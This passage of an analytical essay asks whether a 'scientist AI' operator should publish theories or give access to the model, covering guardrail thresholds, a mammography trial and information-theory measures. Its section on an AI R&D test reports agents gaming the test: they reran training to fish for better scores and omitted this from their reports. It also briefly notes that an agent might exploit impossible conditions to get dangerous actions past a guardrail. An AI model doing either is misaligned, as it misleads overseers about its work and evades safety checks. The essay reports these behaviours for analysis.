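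Hayek's argument also gives some support to publishing theories. He wanted to deal with scattered knowledge by leaving decisions to the people on the spot and sending them a short summary of everything else. In a market, prices provide that summary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why. A published theory could serve a similar purpose, since the farmer already has the local facts and lacks only the general ones. The health officer who reads about the mould and inspects the grain stores is acting much as Hayek recommended.

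But a price is easy to act on, while a theory may take a great deal of calculation to apply. Von Hippel's own example is custom computer chips. Chip makers knew how to manufacture circuits, and their customers knew what the circuits had to do. The makers gave the customers design software instead of publishing a treatise on chip design or trying to learn every customer's business. The software let customers do their own part of the work without knowing everything the makers knew. That is closer to access to a tool than to a theories-only release.

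### Judging an action before it happens

A guardrail needs local facts of this kind for every action it evaluates. Bengio and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps. Suppose an AI agent that manages a grain store proposes to spray it with a fungicide tonight, and a rule forbids exposing anyone to hazardous chemicals.

1. The world model generates plausible readings of the rule. "Anyone" might mean people in the building, neighbours downwind, or people who later eat the grain.
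2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of these readings. The risk might be 0.1% for people in the building, 3% for the neighbours and 0.5% for people who eat the grain.
3. The guardrail compares the estimate with a threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the risk to the neighbours alone is enough to block the spraying.

After blocking an action, the system could hand the decision to a person or to a simpler AI with narrower powers. Bengio and colleagues also propose that the guardrail reject requests that rest on contradictory or nearly impossible assumptions. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition is impossible, and a capable agent might exploit that to get a dangerous action approved.

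The 2026 design applies a similar check to the predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues measure how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm compared with withholding it. They use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

increase in risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The system withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds reaches a threshold, say 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of a poisoning from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the log-odds by 1.6, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 20% to 21% increases them by only 0.06, so the system releases it, even though it adds more than twice as many expected poisonings. A log-odds threshold is therefore much better at stopping answers that multiply a small risk than answers that add a little to a large one.

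The check can take earlier questions into account, which would help against someone who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The check also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is often true when a stranger asks a chemistry question but may be false when a doctor needs a dose within ten minutes. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases for separate analysis.

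A published theory could help people write better rules for agents. It could list the dangerous fungicides and recommend a safe distance from houses. But whether an agent can safely spray tonight depends on the wind, how much fungicide is left in the tank and whether the neighbours are at home. Somebody has to give the model those facts before the agent acts, and then do the same for the agent's next action.

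### Reading one patient's scan

Medicine offers better evidence, because researchers have compared experts working with and without a model. In breast screening, the theory is already public, since radiologists learn from textbooks what tumours look like. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what an AI system adds.

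Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening with AI. In the second group, the AI system analyzed each scan, routed it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

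| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI therefore found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had fewer scans to read. Judging by the rates, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the group without AI, or roughly 1.5 more for every thousand women.

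The benefit to the women's health is less certain. The main purpose of the trial was to check that AI did not increase the number of cancers that appear between screenings, and it met that aim. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group had only about 11 fewer of these cancers, while screening detected nearly 80 more. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found later or never caused harm. Longer follow-up would show how many lives the earlier detection saves.

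Even so, the trial comes close to the relevant comparison. Both groups had trained readers with access to everything published about breast cancer, and the group that could also run a model on each scan detected more cancers. This gain did not come from a new theory of the disease. The system is not a scientist AI and doesn't produce theories, so the trial didn't test whether a good written account of what the network had learned would have helped the radiologists as much. With such an account, they would still have had to apply it themselves to each scan from about 53,000 women.

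### How experiments change the theories

The research cycle also requires using the model, both to choose each experiment and to learn from its results. The usual measure of how much an experiment would reveal is the uncertainty about its result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true theory. Uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

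In the farming district, the well theory has a weight of 25% and the mould theory 75%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the cause. Following one person who drinks from the well but eats no stored grain for a year would yield

0.557 − 0.424 = 0.133 bits

or about a sixth of that uncertainty. Suppose the risk for people who do both is 50% under the well theory and 45% under the mould theory. Following one of them would then yield only 0.0014 bits, about a hundredth as much.

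With two theories and two groups of people, a researcher can compare the options by hand. In practice there are too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate network to generate good ones. The scientist AI would produce the training examples by picking a theory according to the current weights and simulating the result of a candidate experiment if that theory were true. They also want a guardrail on this network, because the most informative experiment might be dangerous or unethical. An operator could publish the best proposals along with the theories, but a laboratory that lacks the right equipment or has unusual samples would want to know the best experiment it could do itself.

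Suppose researchers then follow 20 people who drink from the well and eat no stored grain, and six fall ill within the year. If the mould theory were right, we would expect about one case. The weight of the well theory rises from 25% to 99.8%, and the estimated risk for the farmer in the original example rises from 13% to 40%. If she had read last year's report and kept drinking from the well, she would now be relying on a risk estimate a third as large as it should be.

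The operator could correct this by publishing a new report, and a single sentence would be enough for a finding this simple. Established theories also rarely change this much. Germ theory, for example, has needed no urgent revision for a long time. The problem is greatest for competing new theories when there is little evidence to decide between them, and a scientist AI would presumably produce many of these.

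Access would also let outsiders use new results before the operator does. A researcher could add this morning's measurements to a query and ask the AI how they change its conclusions. A researcher who has only the published theories must either work out the effect alone or send the measurements to the operator and wait for the next release. If the measurements are confidential, the researcher may not be able to send them.

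### Could the operator run these services itself?

Supporters of a closed model can answer much of this by pointing out that none of these uses requires everyone to have free access to the model. An operator could run the guardrail as a service that receives a proposed action and returns only a decision to allow or block it. A hospital could license a system that only reads scans. The Swedish trial worked in much this way, and the women benefited from tailored answers without questioning the model themselves.

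The reply is strongest where the questions always take the same form. For example, a system that takes in a scan and returns a few marks would give a poisoner very little useful information. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a general scientist AI to train narrower systems that know only one field, so a hospital might not need the general model. Even a guardrail service would need some care, because a user could submit a series of harmful plans to find out which it rated most dangerous. The service would reveal less if it returned only a decision instead of a probability.

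However, anyone who makes this reply accepts that tailored answers are worth a great deal, and gives up on a theories-only release in favour of a form of mediated access, in which the operator or its partners decide which services exist. They would have to know about a need and have a reason to meet it. Breast screening has a large public programme behind it and millions of similar scans, but a farming district with an unusual liver disease has neither. Erdil and Barnett point out that companies capture little of the benefit of research and will therefore prefer to sell other services. For the same reason, an operator that depends on income would tend to neglect people who can't pay, although a charity or a government might fill some of the gaps.

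Research is the hardest use to turn into a service. A chemist who studies the mould toxin can't say in advance what she will need to ask, because each question depends on the last answer. Her questions may also look the same as a poisoner's, since both would want to know how the toxin enters liver cells and which changes to the molecule would alter its effect. The operator could vet the chemist instead of her questions, but that takes time and favours researchers at well-known institutions. Researchers the operator turned away, or never heard from, would have only the published theory and what they could work out from it.

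## Can people work out a theory's consequences without the model?

If the operator denied a chemist access to the model, she would still have the published theory, her own samples and a computer. How much she would lose depends on how hard it is to derive the answers she needs from the theory. If the calculations were effortless, she would lose very little.

### If calculation were free

If anyone could do any calculation instantly and for free, a theory plus the user's own data would be worth at least as much to her as any answer derived from them. This is the easy direction of a theorem from the early 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell, which shows when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision.

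The proof takes a few lines. Let *T* be the published theories and their weights, *D* the user's own data, and *A* the answer that the model would calculate from *T* and *D*. Whatever rule she would have used to act on *A*, she can use without the model, by calculating *A* herself and then applying the rule. She makes the same decisions and gets the same results. She can also use details of *T* and *D* that *A* leaves out, so she may do better:

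best average result using *T* and *D* ≥ best average result using *A*

If the model's answers contain random errors, she could reproduce those too by tossing coins. The converse is the harder part of Blackwell's theorem to prove. If one source is at least as good as another for every decision, people can always produce the second from the first by calculation and added noise.

The farmer's case shows how the theories can be strictly better than an answer from the model. The model put her risk at 13%, but she can't work out from that number what to do about it. From the two theories, she can see that the well is the only part of her risk she can change. If people who avoid both the well and the grain have a 4% risk, giving up the well would bring hers down to 4%. To learn this from the model, she would have to ask a second question.

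The proof assumes that the answer depends only on the published theories and the user's data. This assumption fails if the operator publishes two theories while its model averages over thousands, or if the model used local rainfall records that the operator left out of the release. The proof also takes the user's data as given, but a farmer who could question the model might learn which facts to collect.

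Another assumption is that nobody else reacts to what the user knows. If every farmer could calculate her own risk, those at low risk might stop buying health insurance. The price would rise for the others, and the market might collapse. All the farmers could then be worse off than if none of them knew their risk. The assumption that fails most often, though, is that calculation takes no time or resources.

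### Short rules and long calculations

Bengio and colleagues argue that describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it. One of their examples is the board game Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code and in principle determine the best move in every position. But a standard board allows more than 10^170 legal positions, so no computer can search them all. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading human players, needed a large neural network to choose good moves. It became stronger than any human by learning from games it played against itself, which means much of its skill followed from the rules alone. A beginner with the rulebook has almost none of that skill, although players have since learned from Go programs' moves.

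Quantum mechanics is a more practical example. Its basic equation fits on one line, but describing *n* particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2 to the power of *n* numbers. For 50 particles that is about a thousand trillion, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Chemists therefore can't calculate exact predictions for large molecules, and rely on simulations that take a lot of computing or on neural networks that approximate those simulations.

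A question can also be hard because it asks about causes rather than effects. A theory usually describes how causes lead to effects, so it may be easy to calculate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. Someone who sees wet grass and wants to know whether it rained has to consider snow, sprinklers and everything else that might have wet it. Doctors nearly always have to work backwards like this, from symptoms to cause. Bengio and colleagues note that people rarely ask about an effect when they already know all its causes, which is the one case where reading the theory would be enough.

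Bengio and colleagues make this argument to show that a scientist AI could learn from less data than a language model. Because the laws are short, a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments should be enough to identify them, and simulated cases can supply the rest of the training. The same pattern is a problem for a theories-only release, because the operator would publish only the laws, which are the part that is short to state.

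How much this matters depends on what people want to know. Bengio and colleagues say only that the pattern "seems generally true", and it concerns a machine that can answer any question a theory covers. Many useful questions are much easier than the hardest ones such a machine would have to answer. Engineers used Newton's laws to design bridges long before there were computers, because the forces on a beam at rest are simple to work out. But the same laws give no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another. Likewise, people can tell at once from the mould theory that grain should be kept dry, but not which compound would neutralise the toxin.

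### Theories that are cheaper to use

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". He immediately called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complicated atoms without too much computation, and chemists and physicists have since found many. People often quote his remark to show that a fundamental theory is of little use without the means to calculate, although he made it when calling for these methods.

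Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about the scientist AI. They regard chemistry and biology as theories that are less general and less accurate than quantum mechanics but require much less computation. They expect the system to find such theories without special instructions. In a large system, the world model would rely on the inference machine to estimate how well each theory fits the data. When a theory requires too much calculation, the estimate will tend to be too low, and the theory will lose weight. For a large molecule, the system would therefore give more weight to an approximation from chemistry than to the exact equations.

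An operator could publish these theories that need less computation along with the fundamental ones. This is a good reply to the examples of Go and quantum mechanics. Density functional theory, which Walter Kohn and colleagues developed in the 1960s, shows how well it can work. They proved that, for a molecule in its lowest-energy state, chemists can use the density of the electrons at each point in space instead of the full quantum description. In the usual form of the method, doubling the number of electrons multiplies the computation by about eight, whereas in an exact calculation each added particle multiplies the computation again. Chemists worldwide now use programs based on the published theory. However, the theory contains one term that nobody knows exactly, and the common approximations for it give poor results for some materials.

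A theory whose consequences the inference machine can work out easily may still require too much calculation for a reader. A large neural network does billions of operations in a fraction of a second, and the selection that Bengio and colleagues describe would favour theories that suit such a network rather than a country doctor. They write that even the best scientific theories explain data well mostly when people combine them with simulators and other calculation tools.

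The operator could correct for this by looking for theories that a particular kind of reader can use. For the farming district, it might publish a full account of how the mould makes its toxin, a program that predicts mould growth from weather records, and a rule that grain with more than 14% moisture (an invented figure) is unsafe. Anyone with a moisture meter can apply the rule, but it would give wrong answers in some conditions, so the operator would also have to state where it holds. Some problems may have no simple rule. Go players have centuries of proverbs, for example, but nobody has found a short rule for choosing the best move.

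### Measuring what a reader can get out of a theory

Ordinary information theory does not distinguish between having a theory and being able to use it. Anything that follows from a message counts as part of the message, however long the derivation. For example, a complete guide to perfect play in Go would add no information to the rules of the game, because the guide follows from the rules.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed an alternative in 1988. Bennett suggested that the value of a message may lie in the work it saves its receiver. A table of the moon's and planets' positions for the next hundred years contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but its owner doesn't have to do the calculations again. Bennett called the corresponding property *logical depth*. Roughly, it is the time a computer needs to produce an object from a nearly shortest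 description of it:

depth of *x* = shortest running time of any program that prints *x* and is at most *s* bits longer than the shortest such program

Here *s* is a small allowance that the user of the definition chooses. Without a limit on length, the depth would always be small, because a program could store the whole object and print it. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program does little more than store and print the record. A complete table of best moves in Go is probably very deep, because a short program could generate it from the rules by exhaustive search, but would run for longer than the age of the universe.

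Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. If the answers people want are deep and the published theory is short, readers can't avoid the long computation by being clever. But we rarely know that an object is deep, because no program can calculate depth in general and somebody may always find a quicker method, as OpenAI's model did in October for multiplying large tables of numbers. Even an operator that knows its own method was slow cannot rule out a faster one.

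Depth doesn't depend on who is reading, but to judge the value of publishing a theory, we also want to know what a particular reader can do with it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Yilun Xu and colleagues, defines information in a way that depends on the reader. It starts with the example of an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. In ordinary information theory, the message contains a great deal of information about the plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

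Let *V* be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The reader's uncertainty about *Y* is the average surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens) under the best method in *V*. Usable information is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces that uncertainty:

usable information in *X* about *Y* = uncertainty about *Y* without *X* − uncertainty about *Y* with *X*

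If *V* contains every possible method, this equals the ordinary measure, which is Blackwell's ideal case again. With a smaller *V*, a calculation can increase the usable information in a message, though never the ordinary kind. Decrypting a text is one example, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. The two measures can also differ without encryption. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), data that encode an answer in a highly nonlinear form can hold much information in total but little that a given model can use.

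An invented example shows the size of the effect. Half of a group of compounds neutralise the mould toxin, so before any calculation the chemist is uncertain by one bit about each. The published theory, together with a compound's structure, settles the question completely, and in the ordinary sense she has the full bit. But she can afford only a rough calculation that is right 70% of the time. The usable information is then

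1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits

If the inference machine were right 95% of the time, its answer would give her 0.71 bits, about six times as much. Collecting more data about the disease would not close this gap. Bengio and colleagues call the uncertainty that remains *computational uncertainty*, meaning that more computing power can reduce it.

The figure can be negative for a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes cases in which a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. A doctor can likewise predict worse by applying a theory to a patient it doesn't fit.

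*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, is the latest work along these lines. It studies how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. It divides data into a part that looks random to the observer and a part with structure that the observer can find. The amount of structure is called *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. Epiplexity is roughly the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, among programs the observer has time to run. The total description includes both the program and whatever it fails to predict.

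This helps to explain why AlphaGo could learn from its own games. A deterministic calculation adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it can reveal patterns that a limited observer could not have seen in the rules. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets. A program that simulates financial crises can teach a risk model a lot, because the model gets only the simulated prices and has to learn what produces them. But if the model also gets the program's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse, because little structure is left to learn.

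That is encouraging for publishers, because it suggests that a theory released as a working simulator could save readers much of the effort of discovery. It probably helps most with questions that one run of the simulator can answer, such as what happens to the grain if it rains for a month. The rules of Go are also a simulator, but running them doesn't show which move is best. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges. To compare a release of theories with open access, we have to estimate the value of the questions and the cost of answering them.

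### Which questions are worth the effort

People will work out an answer from a theory only if the answer is worth more to them than the work costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that outsiders have ten large questions worth $1,000,000 each and ten thousand small ones worth $1,000 each, so that each kind is worth $10 million in total. A drug company might need the answer to a large question to decide whether to run a trial, and a farmer might need the answer to a small one to decide whether to throw out a season's grain. Working out an answer from the published theory costs $100,000 for a large question and $2,000 for a small one. The model could answer any of them for $10.

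With open access, people ask every question and gain $19.9 million after costs. With theories alone, they gain $900,000 on each large question, or $9.0 million in total. They don't work out the answers to small questions, because each would cost twice what it is worth. The theories therefore deliver 45% of the value of open access. The table shows how the gains, in millions of dollars, change with the costs.

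| | Large questions | Small questions | Total | Share of open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access at $10 an answer | 10.0 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 100% |
| Theories only, at the original costs | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 45% |
| Large questions cost $10,000 instead of $100,000 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 50% |
| Small questions cost $500 instead of $2,000 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 70% |
| Small questions cost $200 instead of $2,000 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 85% |

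Making the large questions ten times cheaper to answer adds only $0.9 million, because people were already answering them, while doing the same for the small ones adds $8.0 million. Lowering the cost of a small question adds nothing until it falls below $1,000. After that, each further dollar saved per question adds $10,000, because there are ten thousand small questions. In reality small questions would differ in value, so the gains would begin earlier and grow more smoothly.

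The 45% figure assumes that the two kinds of question are worth the same in total. With 100,000 small questions instead of 10,000, the theories would deliver only 8% at the original costs, but 82% if answering a small question cost $200. So whether most of the value lies in a few discoveries or in many particular answers matters a great deal when calculation is expensive, but much less when it is cheap. A supporter of publishing could answer the objection by showing that people will soon be able to answer small questions cheaply by other means, even if those questions are important.

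Users could also share calculations. If 500 farmers have nearly the same question, one agricultural college can do a $2,000 calculation for all of them, at $4 per farmer. The earlier example treats every question as separate, which is the worst case for a theories-only release.

### Public AI models as a substitute

The most obvious alternative is an existing commercial AI system. A farmer could paste the published theory and her blood test results into a public chatbot and ask what her risk is. If the chatbot answered well enough, it would do much of what the inference machine does.

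Such systems are quickly getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given score, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, had earlier estimated a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

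If the $2,000 in the example were entirely the price of AI calculation and fell 13-fold a year, it would drop below $1,000 in about three months and reach $200 in about 11. But Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows over time. Two years after an AI model first reached a given score, the price of matching that score was falling about 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, the fall to $200 would take about 18 months. One reader objected in the comments on their article that some of the decline may come from companies selling at a loss.

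These figures cover only the price of things that AI models can already do, so they can't be used to predict when a public model will first be able to work out a particular consequence of a new theory. The price of a model's thinking also isn't always the main cost. Models can already answer some science questions for a small fraction of a cent, so a farmer who faces a bill of $2,000 is probably paying for something else, such as a long simulation or an expert to check the result. If $900 of her bill pays for the expert, she would gain only $100 even if calculation were free, and the theories in the example would deliver 50% of the value of open access. Another commenter on the article called the cost of checking "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly.

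There is some direct evidence that a language model can use a written theory. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a text-based game where players grow plants and animals. Water turns a seed into a grown plant, a small plant-eater needs one grown plant to grow, and a large one needs two. One language model, the Statistician, predicted what would happen after each action. Another, the Scientist, wrote hypotheses about the game in ordinary language, which the Statistician received as part of its prompt. The program kept a new set of hypotheses if it improved the predictions. If it made them worse, the program usually went back to the old set, but sometimes kept the new one so that the search would not get stuck. A separate program explored the game to collect more evidence.

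When hand-written exploration programs collected the evidence, the Statistician predicted every type of event better with the hypotheses than without them. The Statistician was never retrained, so the whole improvement came from text that a person could also read. A theories-only release would put people with access to a public model in a similar position.

But the test was easy. Both the Statistician and the Scientist were Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and the program selected hypotheses by how much they helped that same Statistician, so the results don't show how well a different model would have done with them. Each prediction also covered only a single step, such as what happens when a player pours water on a seed. In Bennett's terms these consequences are shallow, because a reader who knows the rule needs hardly any calculation to apply it.

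In a harder test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

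The runs in which the models had access to the method are more relevant to the question of publishing. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the score in the original paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them.

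This is evidence that a capable AI system can have a written account of a discovery without getting the discovery's full benefit. However, it concerns only one method, and the newer models were asked to develop a new technique, not just to reproduce SDPO as well as they could. The work also required long experiments on real hardware, where a small mistake can ruin the result. Many consequences of a theory can be worked out by reasoning alone, and public models do better at that. For instance, Astra did not need to run any experiments when Dana Moshkovitz used it to get through a badly written proof.

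The same tests show why checking may continue to take a lot of work. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. A farmer who asks a public model to apply a theory to her blood test would have no transcript to inspect and no way to recognise an answer reached like this. A scientist AI is supposed to be honest by design, so outsiders who use an equally capable public model instead may get less reliable answers. Newer models still need checking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in a November 2026 test of six models on Epoch's own work tasks, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for an employee.

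### Training a new inference machine

Outsiders with enough money could also build their own inference machine from the published theories. Bengio and colleagues write that simulated cases could in principle be enough to train one. The theories already contain the information from the real world, so the only other thing training needs is computing power. If the operator published the theories and weights in a form that a computer could run, another organisation could simulate millions of cases and train its own network on them.

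In the cost example, open access is worth $10.9 million more than theories alone, so a new inference machine would be worth building if it cost less than that and could answer questions for $10 each. No single user would pay for it, since even the most valuable question is worth only $1,000,000, but a company could sell the answers, or a government could provide them as a public service. A network covering only liver diseases might be affordable, but one covering everything a scientist AI knows would be much more expensive.

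The form of the release would matter a great deal. A theory written in ordinary language, such as "mould in stored grain causes the disease", doesn't give a programmer enough detail to simulate a district. Somebody would have to add how fast the mould grows, how much grain people eat and how the toxin builds up in the liver. Language models could help fill in these details, but every guess would add error, and the simulation would gradually come to reflect the guesses more than the theory. Releasing the theory as equations and code would avoid much of this guesswork.

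Public models and new inference machines would also make misuse easier. A poisoner can use the same public models as a chemist, and a new inference machine would have only the safeguards its builders added. As calculation gets easier, outsiders lose less when an operator releases only theories, but keeping the model closed also protects the public less. An operator might therefore publish full simulation code for how mould spreads in a grain store, but describe only in words how the toxin enters liver cells.

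## How much of what the model knows fits into a publishable theory?

The operator of a scientist AI may be unable to publish all its theories. The AI averages over far more theories than anyone could print, and some of what it learns may have no readable form. The earlier examples assumed that the farmer, the chemist and the agricultural college had all the theories and lacked only the means to calculate with them.

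### Averaging over theories

The farmer's 13% risk came from a general formula. For a question *x* and a possible answer *y*:

probability of *y* given *x* = sum over theories *T* of (weight of *T*) × (probability of *y* given *x* if *T* is true)

Suppose a company wants to sell a new fungicide for stored grain, and the world model has three theories of what the chemical does in the body. The figures are invented.

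| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body breaks it down | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| It builds up in the liver | 0.3 | 10% | 3.0% |
| It reacts with the mould toxin | 0.2 | 60% | 12.0% |
| All three | 1.0 | | 15.5% |

The least likely theory contributes more than three quarters of the risk. Someone who read only the leading theory would estimate the risk at 1%, or at 4.4% if they read the top two and rescaled their weights to 0.625 and 0.375. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the fungicide if it used all three theories, but would allow it if it used only the top one or two.

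To see why the average is the best forecast, we can score forecasts by their surprise, the measure behind usable information. If harm has probability *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the average surprise is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Given these theories and weights, *p* is 15.5%. Forecasting 15.5% gives an average surprise of 0.62 bits, compared with 0.75 bits for a forecast of 4.4% and 1.04 for a forecast of 1%. Jennifer Hoeting and colleagues explained in their 1999 tutorial *Bayesian Model Averaging* that the result is general. By this measure, an average over all the models can be expected to predict at least as well as any one of them.

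That expectation is taken over all the theories that might be true. The first theory has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is, a reader who relied on it alone would do about 0.2 bits better than one who used the average. But if the third theory is true, the same reader would do 2.3 bits worse. Averaging therefore gives up a little in the most likely case to avoid a much larger loss in an unlikely one. The guarantee also depends on the weights. If the true theory is missing from the list, a single theory may beat the average.

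Pooling predictions can make them more accurate even when nobody has calculated a posterior. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 social scientists and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers go together with a discussion of racial or gender inequality. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the data, and 0 meant no better than chance. On the main task about race, the scientists scored 0.41 on average, but their pooled predictions scored 0.58. The language models scored 0.42 on average and only 0.48 when pooled, because their theories were more alike. An operator that published only its best theory would lose this kind of gain.

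### Publishing the weights as well

Printing the weights next to the theories would solve this if there were few enough theories to list. With the three in the table, any reader can redo the sum, but nobody can list all the theories in a real posterior. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their inference machine only approximates the average. Even the world model never has a complete list. It finds good theories by searching, which they compare to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, a method that can miss whole ranges. They would start the search with every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least covers those.

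An incomplete list can still give a range. If the published theories have a total weight of *W*, and the sum of their weights times their predictions is *S*, then

*S* ≤ full answer ≤ *S* + (1 − *W*)

because the missing theories could predict anything from no chance of harm to certain harm. If the company's customers see only the top two theories and their original weights, they can work out that the risk is between 3.5% and 23.5%. That is much more honest than 4.4%, but a wide range for deciding whether to spray. To let readers pin a risk down to within 0.1 percentage points, the operator would have to publish theories that hold 99.9% of the weight.

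Conveying what the model knows could take a very large number of theories. Suppose the liver disease involves 20 uncertain questions, such as whether the toxin survives cooking, and each has two possible answers with weights of 70% and 30%. The answers combine into more than a million theories, and the leading one has a weight of only 0.08%. The operator could instead publish the 20 questions and the weights of their answers, which would fit on a page. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to come in pieces like this, each linking a few causes to an effect. But the weights of separate pieces can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent, and the evidence often connects them. For example, if the villagers are ill, evidence that the mould caused it makes the well a less likely cause. Readers would also need to know how the weights depend on one another, and adding that would make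 the published account longer and closer to the full posterior.

A better option may be to publish a random sample. The world model draws theories with probabilities close to their weights, so a reader with 1,000 draws could take a simple average of their predictions. For the fungicide, the result would typically fall within 0.7 percentage points of 15.5%. The accuracy depends on the number of draws and how much the predictions vary, but not on how many theories exist, so the operator would not have to list them all.

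Samples work less well for rare dangers and for readers with unusual data. A theory with a weight of one in 10,000 that predicts a disaster would be missing from about nine out of ten such samples. A reader with her own data would also have to reweight the draws. If her blood test makes sense only under theories that together hold 0.5% of the weight, about five of the 1,000 draws would be useful to her. The operator could publish a bigger sample, but the reader would have to work out the predictions of even more theories, at the costs described earlier. So publishing weights and samples solves much of the problem for common questions about moderate risks, but much less of it for the cases where the model would be most useful to a guardrail or a specialist.

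### Readable theories and unreadable answers

A published theory is useful only if people can understand it. Bengio and colleagues expect that people usually could, because the world model favours theories that are short and easy to calculate with, as human scientists do. Its theories would be written in words or mathematics, and each would introduce a few abstract causes with separate effects.

They don't expect the same of the inference machine's answers. Its immediate answer to a question is often more precise than anything the system could explain, and they write that this answer "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition where the water will go, and might be unable to say how. Much of the system's usefulness would therefore resemble a skill that a description of the theory would not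 pass on.

The proposed remedy is to let users question the explanations. A doctor could ask why the system concluded that the toxin damages the liver, then ask about one step in the explanation, and continue until she was satisfied. An operator that kept the model closed could publish explanations at several levels of detail, but it would have to guess where readers would get stuck, and they couldn't ask the model about a step the operator had thought obvious.

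Bengio and colleagues also consider fields in which human scientists have found no good theory and instead fit a neural network to the data. They think the system could usually do better by splitting the problem into small mechanisms, some of which might contain a complicated numerical formula. A reader could then see, for example, that the dose of a toxin and the patient's age determine the damage, even if she couldn't understand the formula linking them. As a last resort, the "theory" could consist of the parameters of a trained predictor.

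How often an unreadable theory beats a short one depends on the amount of data. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so a predictor with a million parameters of eight bits each starts eight million bits behind a very short theory. If it predicts each patient's record half a bit better, it will catch up after 16 million records. A national health service might have that many, but a village clinic never will. Short theories therefore have the greatest advantage where data are scarce, and unreadable theories are most likely in fields with a lot of data and no simple law.

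To publish such a theory, the operator would have to release a working neural network. Outsiders, including people who wanted to misuse it, could then get answers from the network as well as a theory, though only about one narrow subject. A policy of publishing all theories would therefore require the operator to release the kind of tool it had closed the model to keep from the public.

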